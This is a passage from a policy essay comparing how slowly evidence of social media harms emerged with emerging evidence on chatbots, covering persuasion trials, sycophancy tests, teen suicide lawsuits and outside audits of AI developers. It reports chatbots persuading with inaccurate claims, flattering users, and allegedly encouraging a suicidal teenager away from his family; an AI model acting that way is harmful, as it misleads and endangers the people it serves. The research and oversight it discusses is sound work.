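The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Chatbots were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts and evidence, or with claims that resembled them. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

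In 2026 a related team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, tested newer models in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The models (Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) were more persuasive than paid amateurs, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, which suggests that it came from the number of claims they made. The number of false claims had almost no effect on whether people thought their partner had lied.

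The team contacted participants again in September 2026, which gives the longest view so far of whether such effects last.

| Who did the persuading | Shift straight after the conversation | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for Harris or Trump, 2024 | 2 to 3 points | About a third after one month |
| GPT-4o on British issues, 2025 study | Not comparable (different issues) | 36% to 42% after one month |
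| Six newer and older models, 2026 study | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders, 2026 study | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months (not significant) |

If 40% of the effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months. About 15% remained, so most of the shift seems to fade within weeks while a small part lasts. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. The true remaining effect could also be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and about a third of the participants did not answer the follow-up.

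Even so, a shift of 1.9 points from a conversation that typically took 14 minutes is large compared with the effects found in research on feeds. Persuasion can also change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations of about seven minutes led people to act on real British petitions. In the 2026 contest between a chatbot and professional fundraisers, the chatbot raised far more money for Save the Children, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on new donations.

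All of these chatbots were instructed to persuade, unlike ordinary chatbots. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Steve Rathje and colleagues found no effect on attitudes when they tested standard models on four divisive American issues, but versions instructed to flatter or challenge users sometimes shifted attitudes. The persuasion experiments therefore show what a developer or campaign could do deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that the companies that build the most persuasive models could gain influence by deciding which positions the models argue for.

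No trial has tested whether a slight lean in a chatbot's ordinary answers changes people's opinions over years. Such a lean would probably have a smaller effect than deliberate persuasion. If the standard deviation of people's opinions is about 30 points, the 1.9 points that remained from deliberate persuasion would be 0.06 SD, and by the 16/*d*² rule a study would need around 4,000 people in each group to detect even that.

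### What outsiders can check

Chatbot developers have published more about the values they intend their models to have than social media companies have about their ranking weights. OpenAI first released its Model Spec, a long document describing how its models should behave, in 2024. Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Users can hold a company to such a document, as OpenAI did itself after the April 2025 update.

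But OpenAI launched the update despite the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, and outsiders cannot tell from either document how much weight a company gives to user ratings in training.

Outsiders can, however, ask a chatbot questions and read the answers. This makes chatbots easier to test than feeds, where each person sees different posts and nobody can send the same test to every platform. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 54 models from eight companies. They found that the chatbot in their experiment was about as sycophantic as the average model, and that sycophancy showed no clear trend over time. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores rose by almost one point a year. Models therefore seem to have become warmer without becoming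 more flattering, and users are unlikely to notice such a slow change from week to week.

Test questions miss what happens later in a conversation. In a small pilot, Akbulut and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional tone, so they rewrote its instructions before the main trial. They could do this because they had the full conversations, which outsiders don't have for the public's chats. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that the companies own much of the data on how people use chatbots. Independent researchers rely on transcripts that people post publicly or donate. People presumably share the conversations that are funny, alarming or flattering to themselves and leave out the ordinary ones, which researchers would need to tell how common a problem is.

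Companies publish some findings from private conversations. Anthropic's researchers analysed how people ask Claude for personal guidance, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite this work as finding that flattery is most common in advice about relationships. This evidence is useful, but other researchers can't check it against the original chats.

### The lawsuits over young users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She said he had become deeply attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. That October Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.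 In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others brought by families, without a trial.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They said ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal reply that November. Raine died two weeks before the flattering update, so the case is about how GPT-4o behaved before the update, when OpenAI considered the model normal.

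Section 230 is a weaker defence here because the chatbot's maker produces the words itself. The harder question for these families is causation, as it was for the Los Angeles plaintiff who won against Meta and YouTube. The trials can't help them much because Fang, Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues all studied adults and compared group averages. But roughly three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, according to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite.

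## How far the social media precedent applies to AI developers

Within three years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, chatbots had led to lawsuits and randomized trials, and a developer had withdrawn a faulty version. Comparable developments took much longer with ranked feeds. Evidence about the effects of years of chatbot use may also come sooner than it did for feeds, but judging that requires knowing how long the evidence on feeds took, and why.

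### How long the evidence took

The table gives the dates of five steps in three cases, with the time since the design choice in brackets. Where only the year is known, that time could be off by most of a year.

| Step | Facebook's 2018 formula | X's ranked feed | Instagram and teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design choice | January 2018 | 2016 | 2016, when Instagram began ranking its feed |
| Staff had evidence of a problem | November 2018 (10 months) | 2021 at the latest (5 years) | 2020 at the latest (4 years) |
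| Public allegation based on company evidence | September 2021 (3 years 8 months) | 2021 (5 years) | September 2021 (5 years) |
| Experiment involving outsiders, published | None on the formula; nearest, July 2023 (5 years 6 months) | February 2026 (10 years) | Almost none on teenagers; nearest, 2025 (9 years) |
| Court finding of harm | None (nearly 9 years so far) | None (10 years so far) | March 2026 (10 years) |

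The third row includes only allegations based on a company's own evidence, which excludes looser, earlier accusations such as Pariser's in 2011. For Facebook and Instagram, that evidence came from the Haugen leak. Twitter's own researchers, working with Ferenc Huszár, published the finding that the platform's ranked feed favoured right-wing content.

The closest experiments are substitutes for a direct test. The July 2023 papers tested other changes to Facebook's feed, with Meta's cooperation, and the 2025 results come from adults whom Allcott and colleagues paid to leave Instagram. The Los Angeles verdict is also an imperfect match, because the jury considered endless feeds, autoplay and notifications but no ranking formula.

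A lag of about a decade fits the X experiment and the Los Angeles verdict, but outsiders could dispute the companies' account of particular decisions after four or five years, once they had documents or company research. The lag also depends on the starting date. Facebook made a feed sorted partly by popularity the default in 2009, twelve years before the leak and fourteen before the first papers from the Meta partnership. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) dates X's ranked default to 2021, which would halve the lag for the X experiment, but 2016 is more likely because Twitter had kept a comparison group on a chronological feed since then.

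For X, about seven of the ten years passed before Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment, and analysis and publication took the remaining two and a half. Faster journals would therefore have removed only a small part of the delay.

These three cases became famous because evidence eventually came out. If some harm from a feed is still hidden inside a company, nobody can include it in the table, even though its lag is longer than any listed there. The table also leaves out worries about feeds that turned out to be unfounded.

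### Why it took so long

At least five explanations fit some of this history, and they lead to different expectations about AI.

| If the main cause of the delay was that | Then for AI, expect |
|---|---|
| Companies withheld evidence | Disputes to shrink soon after outsiders see internal test results |
| Effects are small and uneven | Disputes to continue even with full access |
| Products changed while researchers studied them | Trials to describe models that people no longer use |
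| Nearly everyone was already exposed | The best comparisons to be possible now and impossible later |
| Alarm outran the facts | Long, careful trials to find little |

There is good evidence that social media companies withheld information. Meta's Project Mercury stayed private for five years, and the companies cut researchers' access to data. Burnat and Davidson argue that platforms close access as they come to rely more on AI. They pair eight launches of AI features between 2018 and 2024 with eight access restrictions, never more than six months apart. The pairing is weaker evidence than it looks, because large platforms launch AI features so often that almost any restriction would fall close to one. Three of the eight restrictions they list also took nothing away from researchers. One was a track for academics that Twitter opened in 2021, which allowed 10 million posts a month, twenty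 times the standard allowance, though Twitter closed it in 2023. More tellingly, they also found that commercial partners kept extensive access on all four platforms they studied, which makes it hard to believe that privacy was the only reason for shutting academics out.

If Meta had published Project Mercury in 2020, though, outsiders would have had their allegation five years earlier, but they would still have been arguing about a one-week study of Facebook. The much larger trial that Meta ran with Allcott and colleagues found only a small improvement, and its publication did not end the argument. Twitter published its finding about right-wing content in 2021, and researchers still disagree about what that content did to readers. Withholding seems to explain much of the delay before the public could challenge the companies, but the disputes continue after publication because the effects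 are small.

Another possible cause is a shortage of people who can do the research. Lauren Wagner, who formerly worked at Meta and Google, argues in *Want To Hold Tech Companies Accountable?* (2024) that data access will achieve little without more researchers who combine social science with computing. Meta's research platform, for example, holds more than a petabyte of data. Her point applies well to Article 40 requests in Europe, but it doesn't explain the wait for the X experiment, which mainly needed a polling company, a setting that users could change, and money.

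The speed of change matters more for AI than it did for feeds. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, an average of one every eleven days. If a trial took as long to publish as the X experiment did, most people would have stopped using the model it tested by the time it came out. But when a developer releases a model for download, as Meta did with the one Kirk and colleagues altered, researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later, which they cannot do with Facebook as it was in 2020.

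It is getting hard to find people who have never used a chatbot. Researchers can still randomly assign people to a flattering or a frank chatbot. But they will lose the chance to compare people who grew up using chatbots to similar people who didn't, unless they survey children now in places where use is still low.

The prediction that ranked feeds would turn ordinary users into partisans within months went further than the evidence, but teenagers' reports of harassment did not, and nobody needed an experiment to take them seriously. Likewise, it would be a mistake to treat reports of dangerous advice from chatbots and fears that chatbots will slowly shift users' political views as equally well supported or equally doubtful.

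### Writers who draw the lesson, and writers who doubt it

Napoli and Adi (2025), in *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, list mistakes that governments made with social media and, they think, are about to repeat with generative AI. Governments put innovation above other values, relied on companies to regulate themselves, and never set up a dedicated regulator. The history of Facebook's formula supports their doubts about self-regulation, since staff found problems and executives sometimes refused the fixes. The case for a dedicated regulator is harder to judge. Ireland has one, but its slow start on data access shows that creating a regulator is not enough.

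The most detailed comparison is *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024), by Ruth Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford. Appel lists 21 features of generative AI and social media, of which twelve are the same, including personalization, the recording of what users do, and decisions that outsiders cannot inspect. The other nine differ. For example, social media connects people to one another and supplies posts endlessly, while users of a chatbot talk to the chatbot itself, which usually gives one answer at a time and stops when they stop. Appel concludes that most of the differences are matters of degree, so lessons from social media carry over. She discloses that she has worked on two research projects with Meta.

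Counting the features AI shares with social media cannot show whether the delay in evidence of harm will recur, because most of those features did not cause it. It matters a great deal that companies record what users do and outsiders can't see the records, but much less that both technologies can cover any topic. Appel bases her practical advice on similarities like this lack of access. She wants access programmes with enough staff, permission to publish, and legal protection for researchers who test a product in good faith. She also wants AI companies to hire more social scientists, since their recruiting favours engineers.

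Some writers who draw lessons for AI from social media assume that the harm is settled. *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* cites a 2022 survey in which Americans blamed social media for coarser political debate and partisan polarization. Public opinion is weak evidence of the cause, and experiments published since then have mostly found small effects. The safer lesson is that the evidence came slowly. A former member of TikTok's safety staff, writing for Tech Policy Press, argues that AI leaves even less time to correct course, because adoption that once took decades now takes months.

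The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank (ITIF, 2025), doubts that anyone could have used the lesson at the time. It argues that hindsight makes the companies' mistakes look obvious, that nobody could have predicted today's social media twenty years ago, and that nobody can predict AI's effects now. It concludes that premature regulation risks a massive economic cost. This is a fair argument against early bans and detailed design rules, especially since the first year of Australia's age limit shows how hard it is to make a rule work. But it is a poor argument against measurement, because recording what chatbots are doing to people becomes more valuable if nobody can predict it, and a survey or a research archive costs far less than a ban.

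In *Beyond Social Media Analogues*, Gregory Dickinson warns about lawyers' instinct to use analogies when they encounter a new technology. He was writing about the Supreme Court's social media cases, not AI, but his warning also applies to using social media as an analogy for AI. This raises the question of which differences between a feed and a chatbot would change how long evidence of harm takes to emerge.

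### Where a chatbot differs from a feed

Holding a company accountable for results requires outcomes that people can see and trace to it. Single answers from a chatbot meet both conditions better than posts in a feed do. Outsiders can compare the answers with the developer's published rules, and the developer can't blame a bad answer on other users, as social media companies could with a feed full of angry posts.

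Published rules and a transcript help people assess a chatbot's answer, but not its later effects. If someone follows poor advice and loses a friend six months later, neither shows whether the chatbot was responsible.

Privacy makes chatbots harder to study than feeds, where researchers could at least collect public posts. Volunteers can donate their chats, but many people would be more reluctant to hand over a year of private conversations than a list of posts they had scrolled past. Appel mentions scholars who would extend Europe's Digital Services Act to generative AI, but this would help only if regulators start approving researchers' applications for data.

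Experiments on individuals could teach researchers more about chatbots than they did about feeds. Chatbots don't connect users to one another, so a trial that changes one person's chatbot will not be distorted by friends who still use the old version. But chatbots may have a different system-wide effect, because one that leans slightly one way could lean that way for everyone who uses it. Feeds pushed people in several directions at once, and some of the effects presumably cancelled out.

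If public opinion on a question follows a bell curve and is split 50 to 50, a chatbot that moves everyone by 0.03 standard deviations in the same direction would change the split to about 51.2 to 48.8. That could decide a close referendum, but a study would need nearly 18,000 people in each group to detect the shift reliably. No one has found a chatbot's lean having such an effect. A chatbot that flatters might also lean towards whatever each user already thinks, and then the shifts would mostly cancel out, as they may have done with social media feeds.

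Lawsuits may bring out AI developers' internal documents sooner than they did social media companies'. Because a chatbot's words may count as its developer's own speech, Section 230 protects AI developers less than it protected Facebook, and plaintiffs are more likely to reach discovery. But developers can still settle, as Character.AI and Google did with Megan Garcia, and then the public never sees the evidence a jury would have seen.

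### Who checks AI developers now

Outside checks on AI developers expanded quickly in 2026, mostly by agreement with the companies. The most developed are METR's checks on the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its own models. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought showed little, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

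Such a review is useful because it separates the question of whether a company is right from whether it has shown this. Facebook's outside critics in 2018 had no one who could do this.

METR's access then grew. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving access like that of Anthropic's employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. The six METR staff members may publish their findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto publication. But it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

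A review published five days later shows how much the terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing.

In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and publish a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated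 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is still "independence by permission", Michael Wagner's phrase for the 2020 election project. One important improvement is that METR can tell readers that something is missing and roughly what it is, whereas the academics who worked with Meta often didn't know what they weren't seeing. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of the missing part, just as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

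The American government's main effort is an accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

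| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. Financial auditing has the same problem, but laws and professional penalties limit it there, while these pledges are voluntary.

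Neither arrangement covers the slow effects of the values that models express. METR's reviews deal with catastrophic risks, such as models acting against their developers' intentions or speeding up AI research. Anthropic's August report adds chemical and biological weapons, but its three subjects don't include how a year of conversations affects a user's friendships or politics. The accord has the vaguer aim of monitoring "model safety". *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report reprinted in The Jerusalem Post, gives only one example, which is ensuring that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could read "model safety" broadly enough to include loneliness or flattery, but nothing published so far requires it.

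There are sensible reasons for this emphasis. A model that breaks into computer systems could do enormous damage in a day, and a developer can test for it before launch. Slow effects are less urgent and much harder to test for. But companies have a poor record of reporting such harms themselves, and the existing checks could cover them with little extra effort. An evaluator with employee-like access could ask to see a developer's long-running tests on users, though it would have to know to ask and would need different skills. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face made a similar point about skills in October, saying that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are assessing.

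A developer could also run the missing study by inviting a random group of users to spend a year on a less flattering version of a chatbot, then comparing their well-being and opinions with those of users on the ordinary version. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would take about 35,600 people in all, or one in 14,000 of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Asking for consent would avoid Facebook's mistake in its emotional contagion experiment. Volunteers would not be typical users, many would drop out, and the model would probably be obsolete by the end. Even so, the study would provide far better evidence about slow effects than four-week trials with a few hundred people per group.

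### Predictions that could prove false

If the comparison with feeds is sound, these four predictions about the next few years should hold. Events could refute each of them.

1. Developers will fix or withdraw most faults that users can see in a single answer within a month of widespread complaints. OpenAI took less than a week over its flattering update. If a third or more of such faults between now and the end of 2028 last longer than three months, the prediction is wrong, and being able to question a model matters less than it seems to.

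2. At the end of 2030, eight years after ChatGPT's launch, major official reviews will still disagree about whether ordinary chatbot use makes people lonelier or changes their politics. The prediction fails if bodies such as the US Surgeon General and the National Academies of Sciences give the same answer on the direction and rough size of the effect.

3. The first large randomized trial that follows ordinary chatbot users for at least a year will find average effects below 0.1 standard deviations on both well-being and political attitudes. A larger effect would mean that feeds are a poor guide to chatbots. It would also be easy to confirm, since about 1,600 people per group are enough to detect an effect of that size.

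4. The public will first learn in detail what a developer knew about slow effects on its users from a leak or a lawsuit, and not from an auditor hired under the White House accord. This is the least certain of the four. OpenAI explained its April 2025 failure within days, and its researchers helped to run the first large trial of ChatGPT's effects on users' social lives, so a developer might publish such findings itself. An auditor's report that estimated effects on users' well-being or opinions would also refute the prediction, if it came out before any leak.
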